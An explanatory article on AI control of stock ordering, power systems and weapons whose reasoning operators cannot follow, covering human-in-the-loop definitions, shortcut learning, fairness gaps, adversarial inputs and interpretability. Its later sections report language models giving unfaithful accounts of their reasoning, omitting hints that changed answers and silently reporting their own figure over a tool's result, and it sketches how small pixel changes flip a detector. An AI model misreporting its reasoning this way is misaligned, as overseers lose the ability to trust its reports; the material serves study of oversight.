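# AI Control of Supply Chains, Infrastructure and Weapons When Operators Cannot Follow Its Reasoning

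## What an opaque control system is and who oversees it

A control system is software or machinery that reads the state of a process and acts to change it, for instance by ordering stock, opening a breaker on a power line or firing an interceptor at a missile. A system is opaque when its users cannot tell why an input produced a given output. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote the rules that control systems followed, so people could in principle look up the reason for any action. Companies and armed forces are now replacing written rules with artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its behaviour from data. The Chinese retailer Alibaba uses a neural network to order stock for an entire shopping platform, some power plants have AI in their control rooms, and the US military picks targets with the help of a system named Maven. Critics fear that such systems will take actions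 no human would have chosen, too fast or too widely for anyone to correct. The usual remedy is to keep a person involved in the decision, and much of the dispute is about whether this helps.

### Sense, decide, act, repeat

Engineers describe control as a loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides the loop into three parts. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller calculates a command from the measurement and a target value (the "set point"), and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker carries out the command. The action changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the loop repeats, with each cycle lasting from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor the process on a screen, where they can also change the set points.

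In a stock-ordering system, the sensors are sales records and warehouse counts, and the actuator is a purchase order. The controller between them can be as simple as the classical base-stock rule, which subtracts the stock already in the warehouse or on its way there from a target level and orders the difference.

$$\text{order} = \max\{\text{target} - \text{stock on hand or on order},\ 0\}$$

A hypothetical shop sells 20 units of a product a day. It reorders every 7 days and the supplier takes 14 days to deliver, so today's order has to keep the product in stock until next week's order arrives, 21 days from now. That takes 420 units. The planner adds 80 in case sales run high, for a target of 500. With 300 units in the warehouse and 90 at sea, the rule gives an order of 110.

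An air-defence battery runs the same kind of loop with missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes the sequence. Radar detects an object, and the battery's computers calculate its speed and trajectory. They compare the track with the zones in which the battery may fire, with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and, on some systems, with the result of an electronic friend-or-foe check. The crew consult their rules of engagement, and the object is judged to be a threat or not on the basis of all this information. A command module ranks the threats, if there are several, by criteria that people programmed in advance, and a launcher then fires.

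Crews can run such a battery in manual mode, where an operator authorises each launch, or in automatic mode, where the battery detects and fires by itself within preset limits. Automatic mode exists because supersonic aircraft and better missiles left crews less and less time to respond.

### How much the person decides

A decision-support system recommends an action, which a person then approves or rejects. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). The stock-ordering rule becomes decision support if its result goes to a planner instead of the supplier, even though the arithmetic is the same.

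A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the system acts and no one can approve or stop the action.

People do not use the words as those definitions do. Bode and Watts, adapting a scale by the robotics professor Noel Sharkey, distinguish five levels of control over a weapon and assign the labels differently.

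| Arrangement | Can the weapon fire without approval? | Label in Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|
| A person deliberates about a specific target, then attacks | No | in the loop |
| A person chooses from a list of targets that software suggests | No | in the loop |
| Software selects the target and a person must approve | No | on the loop |
| Software selects the target and a person has limited time to veto | Yes | on the loop |
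| Software selects the target and attacks | Yes | out of the loop |

When software selects a target and a person must approve it, there is a human in the loop by the plain definition. Bode and Watts classify this case as "on the loop" because the person only reacts to a target the machine has already picked. Formally, if the operator does nothing, a weapon that requires approval does not fire, while one that is only subject to a veto does. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed the required approval turns into a veto with a time limit. This is plausible, because an operator with seconds to spare and little to go on except the machine's own display will approve unless something looks wrong. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks commentary on human control of AI in general, goes further and calls such control sometimes impossible and sometimes an illusion. It also argues that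 a human in the loop can make a system work less well, as in ship self-defence systems that must respond at superhuman speed.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships and bases from incoming missiles and rockets, has an automatic mode in which it can destroy incoming rockets by itself. Yet in a 2014 parliamentary answer that Bode and Watts quote, the British peer Lord Astor of Hever stated that a human must authorise weapons release even for the Phalanx. These can both be true if "authorise" is broad enough to include switching on automatic mode, but then the person gives authorisation before there is any target to consider.

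American usage is no clearer. The US Department of Defense governs autonomous weapons through its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. So a battery in automatic mode, with an alert officer at the screen, has a human on the loop and is also an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower terms as well. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of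 the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

There is confusion even about what the Pentagon requires. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* states that the Pentagon insists on a human in or on the loop for all AI decision-making. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Published before the 2023 revision, it reports that the Pentagon's directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and that this phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

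The phrase has since entered targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the US military approved in April 2026. The revision contrasts present "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". How much that assurance means depends on which decisions count as critical, how long the person has, what they can see apart from the recommendation, and what happens if they do nothing, none of which the label specifies.

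### Where opacity comes from

How closely people supervise a system is separate from how well they understand it. A household thermostat is easy to understand and runs unsupervised, while a person may have to approve every output of a system that nobody can explain.

The most obvious source of opacity is secrecy. A manufacturer keeps its code from the customer, or a defence ministry classifies it. Bode and Watts had to assemble their catalogue from marketing material, government factsheets, think-tank reports and news stories because militaries publish little about what their air defences can do. Wood and colleagues had to make educated guesses about some military AI. In such cases, though, somebody holds the documents, so disclosure would help.

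It would not help a user who lacks the training to understand them. Bode and Watts argue that operators need a working understanding of how a targeting system makes its choices, including known weaknesses such as a tendency to misclassify tracks. They conclude that air-defence crews do not always have this understanding.

Conventional software with no AI in it can be opaque to the person in charge of it. Engineers wrote the criteria a command module uses to rank threats, but the officer at the console may still be unable to explain why it ranked one track above another. Industrial plants have a similar problem. NIST explains that control loops are sometimes nested, so that a variable in one loop sets the target for the next. An operator who sees a valve close may have to trace the cause back through several controllers. An engineer with the source code and a few hours could probably do this,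 but the operator on shift has neither the code nor the time. Training helps, though Bode and Watts warn that even stringent training is not a complete solution.

Learned models are the third source, and a more fundamental one, because there may be no written reason to find. The base-stock planner, by contrast, can explain every number. The order was 110 units because the target is 500 and 390 are already in the warehouse or at sea. The target is 500 because the product sells 20 units a day, the stock has to cover 21 days, and the planner wanted 80 to spare. Anyone who thinks 80 is too many can say so and change it.

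A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose constants, called parameters, nobody chooses by hand. To train one for stock ordering, engineers run it through past sales histories in simulation, score the orders it produces, and have an algorithm repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the scores. The result is a very large table of numbers. Networks commonly have millions of parameters, and, according to the essay in Scientific American, the most powerful AI systems have trillions. An engineer could print out every parameter and still not know why the network ordered 143 units on Tuesday. Wood and colleagues report that military decision support has also moved from handwritten rules towards training on data.

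The largest civil example that its makers have described in detail shows how far designers can reduce the problem. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the network that, as of October 2025, handled replenishment for every product on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping platform. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the network manages over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million separate stock levels. Its inputs include product category, supplier, delivery time, profit margin, coming promotions, season, recent social media trends, stock on hand and shipments due. Alibaba scores the network on two measures, the share of days that end with a product sold out and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse.

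An off-the-shelf network goes straight from those inputs to an order quantity, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting orders are "difficult to interpret". They combined the network with the old rule, so that the network produces a target and subtraction turns the target into an order. The target is built from five ingredients: short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecast demand, and a constant. The network supplies only the weight on each. They added this structure mainly for reasons other than legibility. It made training much quicker (by the survey's count, one training method needed seven trial configurations to beat a rival, down from 32 without the structure), and it prevented mistakes such as placing a large order for a product already in ample supply.

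The survey describes the result as a form that operators can read, which is partly true. A planner could see that the order was 143 because the target had risen to 533, and that the short-term forecast had most of the weight. The reason it had so much weight, for this product in this week, lies inside the network, which computes the weights afresh from all its inputs each time. The structure also constrains the network less than it seems to, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a network can in principle learn to undo it. They also withhold many details for reasons of corporate confidentiality, which makes the system even harder for outsiders to understand.

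### The person who checks

A reviewer who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still accept or reject its answer, and can be wrong to do either. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, as when a planner approves a mistaken order that the software proposed, or overlooks a shortage because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is correct, or at least better than the alternative, as when a planner cuts a sound order back to last year's figure and runs out of stock.

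The central question is whether it matters that nobody can follow an opaque system's reasoning if the system performs well. If it does matter, the next question is whether a human reviewer fixes the problem.

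## Why control by systems nobody understands is said to be dangerous

People who think it does matter usually argue along these lines.

1. An opaque system acts on features or goals that nobody specified.
2. In new conditions, acting on them stops producing what people want.
3. The operator can neither foresee this departure nor recognise it when it happens.
4. The system acts so fast, and has such direct links to other systems, that the harm spreads before anyone can correct it.

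Therefore such a system will sooner or later do serious harm that its operator could not have prevented.

Of the four premises, only the one about the operator is strictly about opacity. A readable ten-line rule can still serve a badly chosen goal. Any software can encounter conditions its makers never tested, and fast software can spread a mistake before anyone notices. Learning from data makes a system more likely to rely on unspecified features, because nobody writes down which inputs a network should use. But the conclusion needs all four premises, so a safeguard only has to make one of them false.

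### A detector that learned the background

When engineers train a network to label images, they score it only on whether the label is right. Training therefore strengthens the network's reliance on any feature that separates the labels in the training images, even one that has nothing to do with the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Suppose an army wants software that can tell rocket launchers from delivery trucks in aerial photographs. In the training photographs, every launcher stands in a field and every truck in a town. The software uses two clues, each scored +1 if it suggests a launcher and −1 if it suggests a truck. In these photographs, the vehicle's blurry outline is right 90% of the time, and the ground around it is right every time. The software multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and reports a launcher if the total is above zero.

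With a weight of 3 on the outline and 1 on the ground, the outline settles every case and the software gets 10% of the photographs wrong. With the weights the other way round it gets none wrong, so training favours this version:

$$\text{score} = 1 \times \text{outline} + 3 \times \text{ground}$$

It also scores 100% on new photographs from the same collection, and the army starts using it. When a truck parks in a field, its score is −1 + 3 = +2, and the software reports a launcher even if the outline is clearly visible. A launcher hidden in a town scores +1 − 3 = −2, and the software reports a truck.

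Real networks may have a similar weakness. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used a standard collection of radar images showing ten types of military vehicle, and a network named 99.1% correctly. Shaya then trained and tested the network on the same images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. It still named 73.3% correctly, where guessing would get 10%. This shows that the ground in that collection can be used to identify the vehicle, but not that a network shown the whole image relies on it.

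A second experiment comes closer to proving that a network relied on the background. Shaya trained a network to recognise 40 civilian vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from factories, towns and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. A network trained without the outer background scored 30.8% in the new places, so the background had been misleading the first network. But the second network had scored 94.7% in the familiar places, so removing the outer background recovered only a small part of the loss. The ground may also explain some of the remaining loss, because the "vehicle only" images still showed some of it: they were 80 pixels wide, and a typical vehicle fits in a 45-pixel square.

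Large models that process both text and pictures also take shortcuts. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), they may rely on the background even when the object is absent. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes models that choose a likely answer based on a keyword in the question, regardless of what the picture shows.

### A stock controller that starves a region

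A controller's goal can be easy to understand and still be wrong. For example, a distributor might have 600 cases of infant formula in a week when a city needs 600 and a mountain valley needs 200. Delivery costs $1 a case to the city and $4 to the valley. The distributor counts each case of unmet demand as a $10 loss in either place, and its controller minimises the sum of delivery costs and losses. Each case sent to the valley instead of the city adds $3 to that sum, so the controller sends all 600 to the city and none to the valley.

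| Plan | City receives | Valley receives | Delivery | Unmet demand | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 600 of 600 | 0 of 200 | $600 | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| Equal shares | 450 of 600 | 150 of 200 | $1,050 | $2,000 | $3,050 |

Two hundred cases of demand go unmet either way, so the controller saves $450 by sending the valley nothing. Nobody asked for this, but the goal includes no term to prevent it.

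Real objectives can have the same gap. A Chinese retailer's allocation algorithm, described in *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025), minimises the costs of lost sales, moving stock between warehouses and serving local orders from a regional warehouse. None of these costs depends on how evenly the shortages are spread. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, report that dispatching software built to maximise total deliveries favours customers near the depot or near each other. They took up the problem after critics accused Amazon in 2016 of leaving minority neighbourhoods off its same-day delivery map. Amazon cited the distance to its warehouse and the low number of subscribers, and reasons like these can lead a company to leave out neighbourhoods even without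 opaque software.

Designers can repair the goal once they have noticed the problem. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) measures unfairness as the gap between the highest and lowest fill rates, where a fill rate is the percentage of demand satisfied. If the distributor adds a $10 penalty for every percentage point of that gap, the cheapest plan now costs $3,600 and equal shares win at $3,050. Chen and colleagues use a different formula, which the dispatching software maximises:

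$$(1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{total}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{min}}$$

Here $r_{\text{total}}$ is the share of all requests accepted, $r_{\text{min}}$ is the share accepted in the worst-served region, and $\alpha$ sets how much the worst-served region counts. They did not aim for equality itself, because a company could achieve it by serving nobody, which shows that a fairness term can also be badly specified.

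The repair need not cost much. *A Dynamic Inventory Rationing Model for Last-Mile Delivery of Medication* (Ata, Chen and Montgomery, 2026) simulated the rationing of malaria medicine among community health workers in Liberia, where patients who find no medicine must travel to a clinic or go untreated. A policy that weighed both cost and fairness cut costs by about 6% compared with one that considered only fairness, and kept about 98% of the fairness score.

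So the hard part is noticing the problem. A planner would see the zero immediately in the table above. If the controller were setting a million stock levels, the planner could easily miss it, and the overall fill rate might barely change.

### Unfamiliar conditions and tiny changes

The launcher detector failed because trucks turned up where the training photographs had none. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares training to drawing a curve through known points. The curve stays near the truth where the points are close together, but nothing constrains it in a wide gap, and a neural network's curve can bend so freely that it may end up far from the truth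 there. The network still gives answers in the gap, and they look the same as its other answers.

In one hypothetical case, a targeting system gives a site high priority because it resembles hostile sites from earlier wars, but the site is now part of a civilian supply operation. The system has matched the pattern correctly, and only someone who knows the area would see that the pattern no longer indicates a hostile site.

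Shaya measured how quickly the network's accuracy falls as images become less like those it was trained on. When the radar viewed the vehicles from a downward angle 15° away from the nearest one in the training images, accuracy averaged 57%. The average was 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

A partly familiar situation could be worse than a wholly unfamiliar one. In one test, the network had been trained on images of 30 of the 40 vehicles at the new angle, but on images of the other ten only from 45° away. It identified the 30 with 69% accuracy, so an operator would have thought it competent at that angle. Its accuracy on the other ten was 9%, compared with 22% when it had been trained on none of the 40 at that angle. It mislabelled almost nine in ten images of those ten vehicles as one of the 30. The network had to pick one of the 40 names and could not answer "unknown". Shaya suggests sending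 an image to an analyst whenever its angle is far from that of the nearest training image of a candidate vehicle, which requires no understanding of the network.

In war, an opponent can deliberately change the conditions a system faces. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points to camouflage, deception and electronic warfare. It also warns that a weapon that keeps learning after certification may no longer be the weapon that was certified. The danger from continued learning lies mostly in the future, since Stadelmann and colleagues know of no deployed system that keeps learning in use.

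An opponent may also be able to reverse an output with a change to the input too small to see. A simple detector might multiply the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight $w_i$ and add up the results. Someone who knows the weights can change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the changes push the score the same way.

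$$\text{change in score} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

For an image of 128 × 128 pixels, the sum has 16,384 weights. If each weight has a size of 0.01, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.02$ in the direction that pushes the score one way moves it by about 3.3, enough to flip a verdict that rested on a score of 2. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically move the score by 0.03, so ordinary tests would miss the weakness. Many deep networks behave much like a plain sum close to any one image, although they are more complex overall. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists such adversarial inputs among the ways an enemy could exploit reliance on autonomous weapons.

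Sometimes a model's output should change when its input changes, but does not. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that still gave this answer when given a version that states that the surgeon is the boy's father.

### What the operator can foresee

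These dangers would be less serious if operators could foresee them. The law of war assumes that they can, at least roughly. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, notes that commanders must reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. It attributes the ethical problem to poor predictability, since nobody expects a weapon itself to bear responsibility.

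The neuroscientist Uri Maoz describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what a human overseer can understand before a weapon fires. The term comes from his April 2026 essay in the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (English title *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion*). Maoz concludes that human oversight may be more illusion than safeguard. He wants far more research into the inner workings of AI, including work that borrows from the study of human intentions.

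A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, accepts much of this but rejects the word "intention". It argues that a targeting model has no hidden purpose, only weaknesses that engineers can measure, such as stale data and sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs. The objection is fair. But even though the launcher detector has no intentions, the officer using it still does not know that it identifies launchers by the ground. The real disagreement is over whether enough measurement could make up for that ignorance.

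### Faster than the news gets back

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar point 66 years earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that automation deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions and of its "real tactical intentions". He had modest evidence for this from draughts programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine eventually, but perhaps long after it had finished its task.

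Wiener also saw why an off switch is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia has working muscles but cannot stand, because no signals come back about the position of the limbs. An operator who can stop a machine but learns too late what it is doing has the same problem. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Even a machine that takes months to cause harm is too fast if its operator learns of its mistakes too late to correct them.

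Wiener's most serious case was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games because there would be no real nuclear wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. He wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

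In some systems, feedback is wrong as well as slow. The valley that receives no formula records no sales. If the controller forecasts demand from sales, it will predict no demand there, and next week's records may show no unmet demand. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes a military counterpart, in which a decision loop relies on data it has itself validated, reinforces its own assumptions and spreads the error.

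The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of judgments a system makes. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection network that judges 95% of image patches correctly. If a product takes 30 patches to cover and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per product is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%.

### Perrow and his critics

How far a mistake spreads depends on what the system is connected to. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) identifies two properties. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately see or understand. It is tightly coupled if its parts are linked so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties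 will have accidents that no one can foresee or prevent. More safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems with both properties where an accident would be catastrophic.

The main objection comes from research on "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams. The researchers argued that some complex, tightly coupled systems run with very few accidents, and they credited clear safety priorities, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and backups.

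Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject the objection. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. This argument applies less well to power grids, where a fault can spread across a region very quickly. But Dulac and colleagues also quote the reliability researchers' own finding that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The operator of an opaque system lacks that knowledge, so the good record of aircraft carriers and control towers is weak evidence that the same organisations could run such a system safely.

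Dulac and colleagues also consider Perrow too pessimistic. They say he treated backups as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or add interlocks. An interlock is a simple independent device or rule that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main controller commands. Designers can guard against an accident without predicting every cause, just as shipbuilders provide lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink. A rule that no region may receive less than half its usual supply would have kept formula going to the valley, even if nobody could explain why the controller had cut it off.

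## Whether a system's reasoning can be shown to its operators

An interlock limits the harm but doesn't show operators what went wrong. A planner who could see that the controller had cut off the valley to save $3 a case could correct the goal. Engineers can provide this insight in three main ways, by building a model simple enough to read, computing an explanation after an opaque model has produced its output, or having a language model write out its reasoning. The last two help only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what produced the output.

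### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make such decisions with models they can read in full. An algorithm still learns the model from data, but it searches only among models of a readable form, such as short lists of if-then rules. It looks for the list that minimises

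$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Suppose a power company wants to predict which underground cables will fail next year. The best list of three rules misclassifies 8% of past cases, and the best list of four misclassifies 7.5%. The totals are 0.110 and 0.115, so the algorithm keeps three rules:

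1. If the cable is over 60 years old and had a repair in the past two years, predict failure.
2. Otherwise, if it carried more than its rated load last summer, predict failure.
3. Otherwise, if it has had more than three repairs, predict failure.

The model predicts no failure for any other cable. An engineer who knows that crews replaced a cable last month can see that the first rule used the old cable's age, and can ignore the prediction. The explanation is always faithful because it consists of the model's own rules.

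Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age. Her best-known example is a three-rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age, sex and past offences. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs that is used in US courts. This is weaker evidence against neural networks than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be readable if its maker published it. The comparison does show that a shorter model leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

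In her work on New York's electricity grid, her team predicted failures from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The team gained more from reading the models than from changing algorithms, because reading them exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models the team ended up with were short.

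This is harder with photographs and text, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some readability into them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt with text, a model called Steerling. Its designers can list the input words and internal concepts that contributed most to any passage it produces, and retrieve similar passages from the training data. That is useful, but a training passage can resemble the output without having influenced it, and nobody can read the whole model the way they could the three cable rules.

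### Explanations computed afterwards

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. This is easy for the launcher detector because it already works by adding up a score for each input. An officer who saw −1 for the outline and +3 for the ground would know that the software reported a launcher because of the ground.

A deep network does not simply add up its inputs, so attribution methods have to approximate how much each input contributed. One method removes each input in turn and records how much the output changes, but this can fail even on a tiny system. Suppose a controller opens a breaker if either of two temperature sensors reads too high, and both do. Removing either reading alone changes nothing, so both sensors score zero, although heat was the only reason the breaker opened. Testing inputs in combination solves this, but each additional input doubles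 the number of combinations.

Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the opaque one, and read the imitation. Rudin objects that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when. Even an imitation that agrees closely with the original may use different factors. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula used race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

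For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. Rudin shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A saliency map shows which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used it.

Language models are even harder to explain. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that standard attribution methods struggle with these models, and that outsiders can access most of the best models only through closed interfaces. It proposes training a separate model to stand in for the language model, but this approach is open to Rudin's objection to imitations.

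### Reasoning that the model writes itself

A language model can write out its steps before it answers, which engineers call a chain of thought. Many researchers treat these steps as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique. About 22% relied on the written steps as a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

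Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step has to matter to the answer, the answer has to depend on the steps, the account has to include every critical cause, and the logic has to be sound. They cite a case that fails the third condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by something like looking up a memorised table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one.

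Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. For example, a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when told that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention the professor. In a 2025 experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Hints switched the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them.

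An operator may see only the final answer, not the working before it. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the working and the answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the working but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Hint appeared in the working but not in the answer |
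|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

The three models that acknowledged hints most often in their reasoning almost always left them out of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. An operator of these models would need access to their reasoning to find out about the hints.

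The percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. When Young used a different grading method, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high as in the earlier experiment, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Rates also varied by type of hint, with models acknowledging a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5%.

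In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test. They argue that an account can leave out the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly, since no short text can include everything. When they replaced whole chains of thought that had failed the test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so those chains had affected the result. They also had three small models write many accounts of each answer. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 accounts close to 90% of the time, while the other two stayed below 50%. Writing more accounts made little difference when the hints were less conspicuous.

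The distinction is sound, but it does not help the operator much. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its accounts would still mention it at least once in 16 tries 89% of the time, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. The operator gets only one account, and if that account omits the factor that decided the answer, the operator cannot use it to find an error in that factor.

One test that needs no hints is to delete a step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. Reasoning can still affect the answer when the figure is low, because deleting a step changes nothing if another step repeats it, as with the two hot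 sensors.

Having a model check the reasoning may not help either. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate session. It flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed a blatantly illogical step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so an operator relying on it would have had about three false alarms for every real one.

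### Looking inside a single decision

Interpretability researchers try to examine a system's computation directly. A language model's internal state at each token (a word or part of a word) is a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals.

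They used this method on one decision by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the tool and then relied on that figure. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active as the model processed the question, and it outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model's answer was correct, but a control-room assistant that did the same could report its own estimate as a meter reading.

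The descriptions are not reliable enough to use without such a check. They often include false details, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says its researchers read them for themes rather than single claims. Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do, but also adds unsupported details. Chen's own training method adds those details more slowly and keeps the gain in usefulness.

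Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, which is that the scoring rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if it doesn't explain what the activation does. For example, in one experiment cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from a similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but a much simpler method classified the same activations better.

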